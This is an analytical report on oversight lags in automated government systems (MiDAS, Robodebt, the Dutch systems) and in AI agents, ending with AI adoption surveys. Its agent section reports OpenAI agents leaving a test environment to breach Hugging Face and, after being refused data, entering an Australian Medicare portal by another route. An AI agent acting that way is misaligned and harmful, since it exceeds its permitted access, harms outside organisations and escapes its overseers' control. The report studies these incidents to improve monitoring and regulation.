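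People had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online or 14 days by post. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in another ruling that some questionnaires went to dormant online accounts. Certain answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the person also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The software could not determine intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

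The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo didn't answer a questionnaire posted to her account in 2014, and in May 2015 she received a demand for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She later admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

When MiDAS handled a case fully automatically, no examiner investigated the discrepancy or decided whether it was fraud. CSG, the agency's consultant, had recommended keeping an examiner to review each proposed decision. Under its plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, so agreeing would have been easier. Staff had hesitated to find fraud because they thought the punishment too harsh, and their hesitation was an informal check on the agency's power. CSG advised the agency to change this culture.

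The staff who remained could do little about a false accusation. In a 2021 ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that when callers disputed a decision, collections staff told them to hang up and call customer service. The head of that unit had no power to stop collection.

Answering on time didn't always prevent collection. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested through its website before the deadline. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It declared its decisions "null and void" and returned the money that September (Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022)).

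### Twenty-two months to stop, ten years to pay

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS goes live |
| April 2015 | The backlog of appeals peaks above 26,000; claimants sue in federal court |
| August 2015 | The agency switches off automatic fraud decisions |
| November 2015 | The US Department of Labor finds that they broke federal rules |
| December 2016 | A first state review finds 93% of the decisions it checked wrong |
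| August 2017 | The final review ends, with $20.8 million in refunds under way |
| July 2022 | The Michigan Supreme Court rules that claimants can seek damages |
| October 2022 | The state agrees to a $20 million settlement |
| January 2024 | A court gives final approval, with payment due by the end of March |

The backlog figure comes from a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog was already growing before MiDAS started, so the system didn't cause all of it. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear when he first gave it, or to which director.

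The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic decisions switched off after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Yet when the Labor Department, the agency's federal supervisor, warned her the next month that software was not allowed to make such decisions, she replied that the agency could find no rule against it. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer had identified.

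Compensation took much longer because the courts had to decide whether anyone could sue, and by what deadline. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month limit for bringing a claim began when the agency first took someone's money. A person whose refund the agency took in early 2014 therefore had to sue that year, about two years before the state published its first error rate. The settlement covered only people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2023). About 3,000 people qualified. Many of the others had never paid anything, but some were excluded because the agency had first taken their money before that date.

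The courts also had difficulty holding an individual responsible, the kind of trouble Bovens and Zouridis had predicted for the controls they described. The agency wrote the decision rules, the software company FAST coded them, and CSG managed the project. In 2023 a federal appeals court gave Moffet-Massey and Geskey immunity from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs in Cahoo's case. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, these four had received notices and a chance to appeal before the agency took any money, and no clearly established law showed that this was inadequate. Claims against the two companies were still pending.

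### What Michigan's reviews show about the missing official

The figures most people quote, 40,000 accused and a 93% error rate, come from different stages of the state's reviews. The 93% applies to about 22,000 cases the state checked first. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency had identified 49,910 people and reviewed 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed by the end of the reviews.

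| How the agency had reached its decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Opened by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The comparison is unusually useful because both groups come from the same agency, computer system and period. The computer's decisions were wrong almost twice as often as the investigators'. But the agency didn't refer cases to investigators at random. They may have received the cases with better evidence of fraud, so we can't credit them with the whole 41-point gap.

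The 44% is alarming too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases with staff involvement, says the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, or 47.5%. Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of those reversals, and without them the rate would have been about 13%. Staff could use the same decision trees as MiDAS, so an official who followed the rules would often repeat the computer's mistake.

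A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The final review concluded that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. An ordinary overpayment would have cost them much less, since the penalty made up most of a bill like Cahoo's.

### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its welfare agency took people's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits. A student who worked all summer and claimed benefits during term could appear to have under-reported their earnings.

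Staff had made similar comparisons in the past, but they usually asked employers for payslips before raising a debt. The new scheme began in July 2015 with staff doing much of the work, and became largely automatic in the second half of 2016. People then had to go online and explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't, the system used the average to calculate a debt. The agency could add a 10% fee, pass the debt to private collectors, or take it from a tax refund. The first letters left out the telephone number of the team that could help.

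The government had cut out the investigation, which was the slowest part of the process. Compliance reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. At the old rate, staff would have needed more than two decades to review that many people.

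The Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had ignored or hidden repeated warnings.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging doesn't fit the law | The proposal that goes to the Cabinet omits the need for new legislation |
| From March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that averages alone can't prove a debt | The department doesn't appeal, so no higher court rules on the question |
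| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticises the scheme's fairness | Officials had given his office misleading information about its legality |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice finds the scheme unlawful | The department leaves the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that it is unlawful | The government stops relying on averages alone in November |

Some people in government therefore had good evidence of the legal fault seven months before the scheme began. A longer span can't explain that part of the delay. Carney's decisions also show how case-by-case review can fail to correct a system. He could cancel each debt he reviewed, but nobody had to apply his reasoning to the other debts that the same formula had produced.

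Legal aid lawyers eventually forced the government to act. When Victoria Legal Aid brought a first test case in 2019, the department cancelled the debt. A second case, Deanna Amato's, ended that November when the government conceded that her debt was invalid. General refunds began in July 2020, and a class action added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission heard about people who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

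### Two Dutch systems that left the decision to officials

System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records on work, tax, benefits, housing and debts to find people at higher risk of fraud. It automated perception and prediction, but officials decided whether to investigate. The Netherlands gave it a specific legal basis in 2014, and cities used it mainly in poorer districts. Civil rights groups sued in 2018. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation for violating the right to private life, partly because nobody outside government could check how the model worked.

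SyRI seems to have harmed far fewer people than MiDAS, but it also achieved little. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any fraud. Anyone it profiled without their knowledge still lost some privacy, a harm that is hard to measure.

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the tax authority used a model from 2013 onwards to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to an official. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no explanation of the score. Without one, an official can't easily tell whether the suspicion is mistaken.

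The most damaging step came afterwards, when the authority demanded repayment. It read the law as all or nothing, so parents who could not prove a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also treated some families as fraudsters for using a suspect childcare agency. The highest administrative court upheld the strict reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019, more than two years after the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of several hundred families.

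A parliamentary inquiry called the result "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The authorities have since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. The compensation scheme covers cases going back to 2005, eight years before the model, so the model can't have caused all the harm.

### Whether span was decisive

If wide span were the decisive cause, the two Dutch systems should have harmed fewer people or faced correction sooner.

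| | MiDAS | Robodebt | SyRI | Childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| People harmed before the stop | About 50,000 accused, with 70% of reviewed findings reversed | About 433,000 | Unknown; no large group of false accusations | Tens of thousands, some before the model |
| Observation lag | 18 months | 20 months | About 4 years | About 4 years |
| Response lag | 4 months | 32 months | 23 months | 26 months |
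| Launch to first general refunds | 3½ years | 5 years | None | About 8 years |

Each observation lag starts at the system's launch, and the response lag starts where the observation lag ends. In Michigan, the observation lag ends with the appeals backlog and first lawsuit, and the response lag ends with the shutdown of automatic decisions. For Australia's Robodebt, the two end points are Carney's first ruling and the end of income averaging. For SyRI, they are the lawsuit and the judgment, and for Dutch childcare benefits, they are the ombudsman's report and the end of the all-or-nothing rule. Starting Robodebt's response lag from the lawyers' advice of 2014 would lengthen it to almost five years.

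Public evidence of problems emerged later for the two Dutch systems than for MiDAS and Robodebt, possibly because automatic demands reach many people at once. Robodebt's fully automatic stage led to a public outcry within months. When a model passes officials a few files at a time, the resulting complaints look unrelated, and each official can give a separate reason for the decision.

The harm in the SyRI case fits the prediction, but the harm in the childcare scandal doesn't. The burden of proof fits all four cases better. Michigan treated people who didn't respond as having committed fraud, Australia used average income to calculate the debts of people who didn't have old payslips, and the Netherlands made parents without complete receipts repay their whole childcare benefit. A SyRI report didn't create a debt by itself, so people didn't have to disprove it to keep their money.

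In the three harmful cases, the agencies also had financial or political incentives to pursue benefit recipients. Michigan's fraud penalties brought in nearly $57 million in one year, according to Metro Times. Australia's government had counted on large savings, and Dutch politicians had demanded a crackdown after a much-publicised benefit fraud in 2013. Like the insurer whose customers have to chase its errors, these agencies at first suffered little when they accused someone falsely.

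Lack of access to lawyers did more to prolong the harm than to cause it. SyRI's opponents were organisations that could challenge the whole law, while people who owed a few thousand dollars to Michigan or Australia mostly faced the agency alone. Dutch parents did go to court, but for years the judges applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority.

Automating detection, decision and collection together still seems to have greatly increased the scale of the harm. A harsh rule does less damage when an official needs several hours to apply it to each case and some officials hesitate to apply it at all. MiDAS and Robodebt removed both limits. But the four cases involve different laws, populations and benefits, so comparing them can't establish how much of the harm would have occurred with officials in place. Michigan's reviews suggest that a good deal of it would have.

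### Automated agencies without a scandal

These cases are known because they failed, so they can't show how often automated agencies fail. Bovens and Zouridis's other Dutch example is speeding fines. Since 1990, cameras have recorded speeding and a central office has sent out fines without any official judging the case. Most people pay. A speed and a number plate are much better evidence of speeding than an averaged wage is of fraud, and the fixed fine doesn't depend on intent. But in 2015 the Dutch ombudsman criticised the authorities for detaining people who could not afford to pay.

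In 2020, Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner driver permits. It found that automation had made the agencies more efficient and their treatment of similar cases more consistent, but that they did too little to check for errors. Since 2019, Estonia has checked its registers when a child is born and offered the parents family benefits without waiting for an application. The Estonian service has operated without a known disaster, but its error rates are hard to find, so it is unclear how often it makes mistakes.

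The Swedish and Estonian systems mostly give people money. If a payment is late or too small, the recipient has a reason to complain at once, and the agency isn't seizing their wages in the meantime. At Sweden's social insurance agency, the trouble came from a fraud-risk model that automated fewer steps than the payment system, because officials investigated the parents it selected. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and *Svenska Dagbladet* found that the model disproportionately picked out women and people with foreign backgrounds.

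Amsterdam abandoned a predictive welfare model before adopting it. The city had built the model to select applications for investigation and had tried to remove its biases. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the model showed new biases and did not clearly improve on the existing process.

### Michigan's next systems

Michigan has not fully settled when it may collect. Claimants sued again over pandemic benefits in January 2022, and the agency paused collection from people who had appealed on time. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025), a court later ordered an end to the pause, and the agency was introducing new document scanning and piloting a chatbot. Its director wrote to state auditors that it had also hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace its old computer system for $78 million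 (Dale, 2023).

A different Michigan department now uses AI to check food aid cases before it pays. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool, built on Google's Vertex AI, looks for discrepancies and flags the cases most likely to contain errors. Staff could review only a small share of cases by hand, and the department wants the tool to scan them all. The department says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision, which would limit the tool to perception and prediction.

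But a 2025 federal law makes states pay a share of food aid costs based on their payment error rate, and wrongly rejecting an applicant doesn't count as an error. Rejecting a doubtful claim is therefore less financially risky for a state than approving it. To test whether its staff correct the tool, Michigan could have a second team decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the flags.

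## AI agents at work

Michigan's food aid tool flags doubtful cases and leaves the decision to a caseworker, but an AI agent can read a file, plan responses, choose one and carry it out before anyone reviews its work. Programmers were the first large group to use agents, so most of what researchers know about supervising them comes from software development. In 2026, agents that companies were still training or testing broke into other organisations' computers several times. Dated records of those break-ins show how long companies and governments took to notice and respond.

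### From approving steps to interrupting

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. By default the user has to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use these controls. It covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, along with almost a million separate actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

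| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, before 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving steps to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, so they haven't necessarily given up oversight. Removing the approval checkpoints lengthens the span, and the user then relies on being able to stop the agent in time.

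The rise in interruptions is small, though. The Decoder, a news site, reported that experienced users interrupted about four more times per hundred turns than new users did, while the share of sessions they ran without approving any action by hand doubled.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic didn't compare how many faults reached the finished code under monitoring and under approval, so the study doesn't show whether monitoring works as well.

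The experienced users are an unusual group too. The table includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may therefore come from the kind of people who keep using the tool this heavily rather than from what people learn by using it.

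Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells agents. It uses the study to argue that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The argument is reasonable for software, which people can test before they release it, but Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower or take another form where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Nobody outside the company can easily repeat the analysis.

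Most agent turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as many new users arrived. The growth didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits contributed a lot to it. A regulator who tracked only new releases would miss this kind of change, because users can let an agent work longer by changing a setting.

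Among the agents that customers had built, a person also appeared to be involved less often in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%). Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

An agent can provide a check on its own work by stopping to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't prevent confident mistakes, which human supervisors most need to catch.

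### Twice the code, thinner review

The software company that pressed its developers to double their output with AI shows more clearly what happens to finished work. Its chief technology officer announced the target in June 2025, with a year to reach it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging them into the shared code.

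| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its early-2025 level. AI may not have caused all of that increase, because developers chose when and how heavily to use it. After accounting for changes that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate the gain from AI at about 1.46 times.

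The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. On the same scale, the number that reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, which was too small an increase to keep up with the growth in pull requests.

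AI review overtook human review within months of the announcement, and the company later began approving some changes automatically. The official measure of progress, the number of merged pull requests, recorded the extra output but not the change in who checked the code.

The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that developers didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If AI had suddenly filled the product with obvious faults, at least one of these numbers should have moved.

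The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that quality held up. A reviewer who approved everything would produce a perfect merge rate. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, and fewer people were reading the code. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for far longer than two weeks. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. He and colleagues accept these limits and claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

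Other studies have mixed findings on whether AI-written code gets less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all pull requests, including those with no trace of AI. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, but the gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests it had more to do with who submitted the code than with the AI.

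*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, even though developers merged the agents' pull requests faster. Both results can be true if agents' pull requests attract discussion in busy projects, while many small projects have nobody available to review anything. The shift at He's company is well documented, but it may not be typical.

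### Nine days to trace a breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 11 July |
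|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its first public statement | 10 |
| 29 July | OpenAI announces that outside researchers are assessing the agents' behaviour | 18 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports | 46 |

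Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cut off the access involved, Hugging Face had already done so.

The observation lag is a short nine days when counted from the breach, but CyberScoop reports that OpenAI dates the behaviour behind the breach to May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before it. Knight Capital's staff had likewise received 97 emails that nobody was assigned to read.

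OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the monitoring OpenAI uses in its products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight. If it is right, much of the delay came from where OpenAI had chosen to monitor its agents, and the company could have found the problem sooner without making them less autonomous.

OpenAI announced the pause 29 days after tracing the breach and may have started it earlier, so it took at most 29 days to change its practice. Its longer-term plan includes tighter network controls, software that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and a central team to handle incidents. Publishing the plan doesn't end the compliance lag, because staff still have to follow it.

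The outside reviewers couldn't determine how early OpenAI could have acted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7–13 July. The account of the preceding weeks therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. Companies and researchers took every step in the table, and no public authority had to approve any of them.

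### A portal, a tip line and a prime minister

An earlier breach in Australia took much longer to become known. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the portal had denied it some of the data. Officials date this to 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia).

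The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates most of the steps below from these messages, so the record doesn't depend only on the developer's account.

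| Australian date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
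| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations | 144 |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

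The news aggregator HeadTopics reports in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice. OpenAI had known of the breach for weeks by then. The company apologised on 29 September and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

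The government agency that ran the portal did not notice the intrusion for 83 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but also said investigators would look at why government systems had missed the breach. The public may not learn the answer, because the government released the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks such incidents.

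The agency's staff moved quickly once they had read the email. They were working on repairs by 14 September, four days after it arrived, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. These steps dealt with one portal. Changing the rules for AI companies takes longer, and people can easily think that change happened earlier than it did.

In November, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said that Australia would require companies to report such incidents immediately. However, the recommendation is only that the government "consider" a reporting duty with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

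In September a minister said he wanted to introduce bills before the end of the year, but by December the government expected to legislate in 2027. The response lag had therefore reached 82 days by 1 December and was still growing. On Liu's measure, it would have ended in September if the urgent review counts as a formal review.

### Breaches that came to light later

The Medicare breach happened three weeks before the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI found it later, when the Hugging Face breach led the company to look back through billions of test and training runs. If another company had not noticed the Hugging Face breach and made it public, OpenAI might not have searched its records, and the Medicare breach might still be unknown.

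According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), an Anthropic manager told the Australian committee that the company had also reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the Hugging Face breach and found no similar cases on Australian sites. But on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest break-in had gone undisclosed for three to four months. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's first statement, so the Hugging Face breach may have prompted it.

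Google's Gemini model reached the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report on the Medicare breach, mentions the incident as earlier news and calls it the first known case of its kind, though Anthropic's tests began earlier. If that report appeared when Australia announced the breach in late September, the delay before the Gemini incident became public was at most almost five months. For both companies, it is unclear how much of the delay came before anyone at the developer knew.

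These known incidents are a selected sample. Developers can still decide whether to disclose a breach, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The measured observation lags are probably too short, because they leave out companies that never search their logs and breaches that nobody has found yet. The sample may also overstate the harm done by a typical breach, because serious breaches are harder to keep secret.

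A duty to report would shorten only part of the delay. If Australia had required companies to report a breach within two days of finding it, its government would have learned of the Medicare case about 27 days sooner. OpenAI would still have taken 54 days to find the breach, unless the law also required it to monitor its agents. A strict duty could discourage companies from looking. Australia appears to have considered the incentives, since HeadTopics says companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

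### Developers and public authorities

The two OpenAI cases have enough dates to separate the company's response from the government's.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI finds it | 9 days | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI tells the organisation affected | None; Hugging Face already knew of the breach | 29 days |
| From OpenAI's finding until it announces a change in practice | 29 days | At most 55 days |
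| From notice to the government until a binding rule | No known rule | At least 82 days, still running |

The 55 days run to the October hearing, where OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company now monitors its models live during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. OpenAI may have made the change sooner, since it had announced better monitoring on 26 August.

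OpenAI changed its practice within weeks of finding each problem, about as fast as the SEC introduced its first circuit breakers. But the SEC imposed those on the exchanges, while a developer that pauses its own training can resume whenever it chooses. Finding the problem, or telling anyone about it, sometimes took longer than fixing it.

There is some evidence that the fix worked, though it comes from a single case described by the company. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had taken no more than 48 hours to tell the New South Wales government about a later case of improper access, and he credited the live alarm (Infobae doesn't specify whether the 48 hours began with the access or with its detection). Australia's federal government had waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare breach. Nothing in Kwon's account suggests that OpenAI had put a person back between the agent's steps, so better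 monitoring alone may have removed most of the delay.

The harm in the Medicare case was possible because the agent could both make decisions and carry them out. When it was refused the data, it chose another way to get it and went ahead without a person's approval. If a person had needed to approve each action, they might have stopped the agent at the refusal. A system that only summarised published statistics couldn't have left a file on a government server. The delay in finding the breach had more to do with the number of runs, because no staff could have read billions of them.

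These agents were both fast and wide in span, and nobody was running narrower ones at the same scale for comparison, so we can't tell from the incidents how much of the lag came from speed and how much from span.

The breaches by OpenAI's agents caused harm while the company was still training or testing the agents, before any customer could use them. A licence required only for releasing a product would have come too late. California requires permits for testing driverless cars as well as for selling rides, and an equivalent for AI agents would have to cover work inside the developer's laboratory.

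HeadTopics reports that Australia's Home Affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between a software weakness being detected and being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. It gives no source for his figures, so they are best treated as rough. But even if institutions had about 30 hours to respond, that time would have run out before Services Australia saw OpenAI's email.

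## AI adoption and AI law since 2021

Most organisations use AI for far less than the agents that broke into the Medicare portal were doing. The best surveys count firms that use any AI at all, and very few record whether a person still has to approve what it does. This limits how well comparing survey results with the dates when rules took effect can show whether AI use is spreading faster than the law is adapting.

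### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 18% said they had in November 2025. The share stayed between 17% and 20% until early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It reached 22% by the end of July, according to Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

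These figures all use the wording that the Bureau adopted in November 2025, which covers AI in any business function. The old question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". Growth figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that a little under 10% of firms answered yes to the old question in September 2025. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled in three months.

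Firms have predicted their own adoption well. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and about that share were. Their current expectations imply a rise of another three percentage points by early 2027. Growth is steady, and much of the use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, only about one in ten of those the Bureau asked.

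Other surveys from late 2025 give much higher figures.

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with five employees each don't, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 96% of the workers have an employer that does. Allen thinks this kind of difference is probably the main reason the surveys disagree. It can't be the whole explanation, because when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census answers by employment, the figure rises only from 18% to 32%. Much of the remaining gap must come from how the questions are worded, which firms are surveyed and who answers. The 78% comes from senior executives,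 who Allen notes may feel pressure to report using AI.

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who run the survey of workers, found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. They compare this with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three. At work, however, generative AI has spread about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*. Offices had to buy those computers, but they can open a chatbot on machines they already own, so equal speed is a modest result.

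Survey results can move in opposite directions. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the Census data to estimate that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%, in the autumn of 2025. That same autumn, the survey of workers recorded its fastest growth so far. In September 2026, the Richmond Fed (2026) still quoted about 43% for workers, only slightly above the 41% of the previous November.

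### What organisations let agents do

A worker who asks a chatbot for a summary, a firm that uses AI somewhere in its operations, and a firm that lets an agent handle a case from start to finish are at very different stages of adoption. The last stage matters most for joint automation, but there is the least data about it.

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. They defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, asked more directly about autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) summarises their results. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater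 savings* (2026) reports on a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, which asked 1,754 business and government leaders about agents' powers. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* covers a survey of workers in small American businesses.

| Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms, McKinsey | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 40% |
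| UK financial firms | Using agents | 80% |
| UK financial firms | Using agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Leaders, EY | Letting agents make or approve material decisions | 41% |
| Small-business workers who use AI | Automating workflows with minimal human involvement | 6% |

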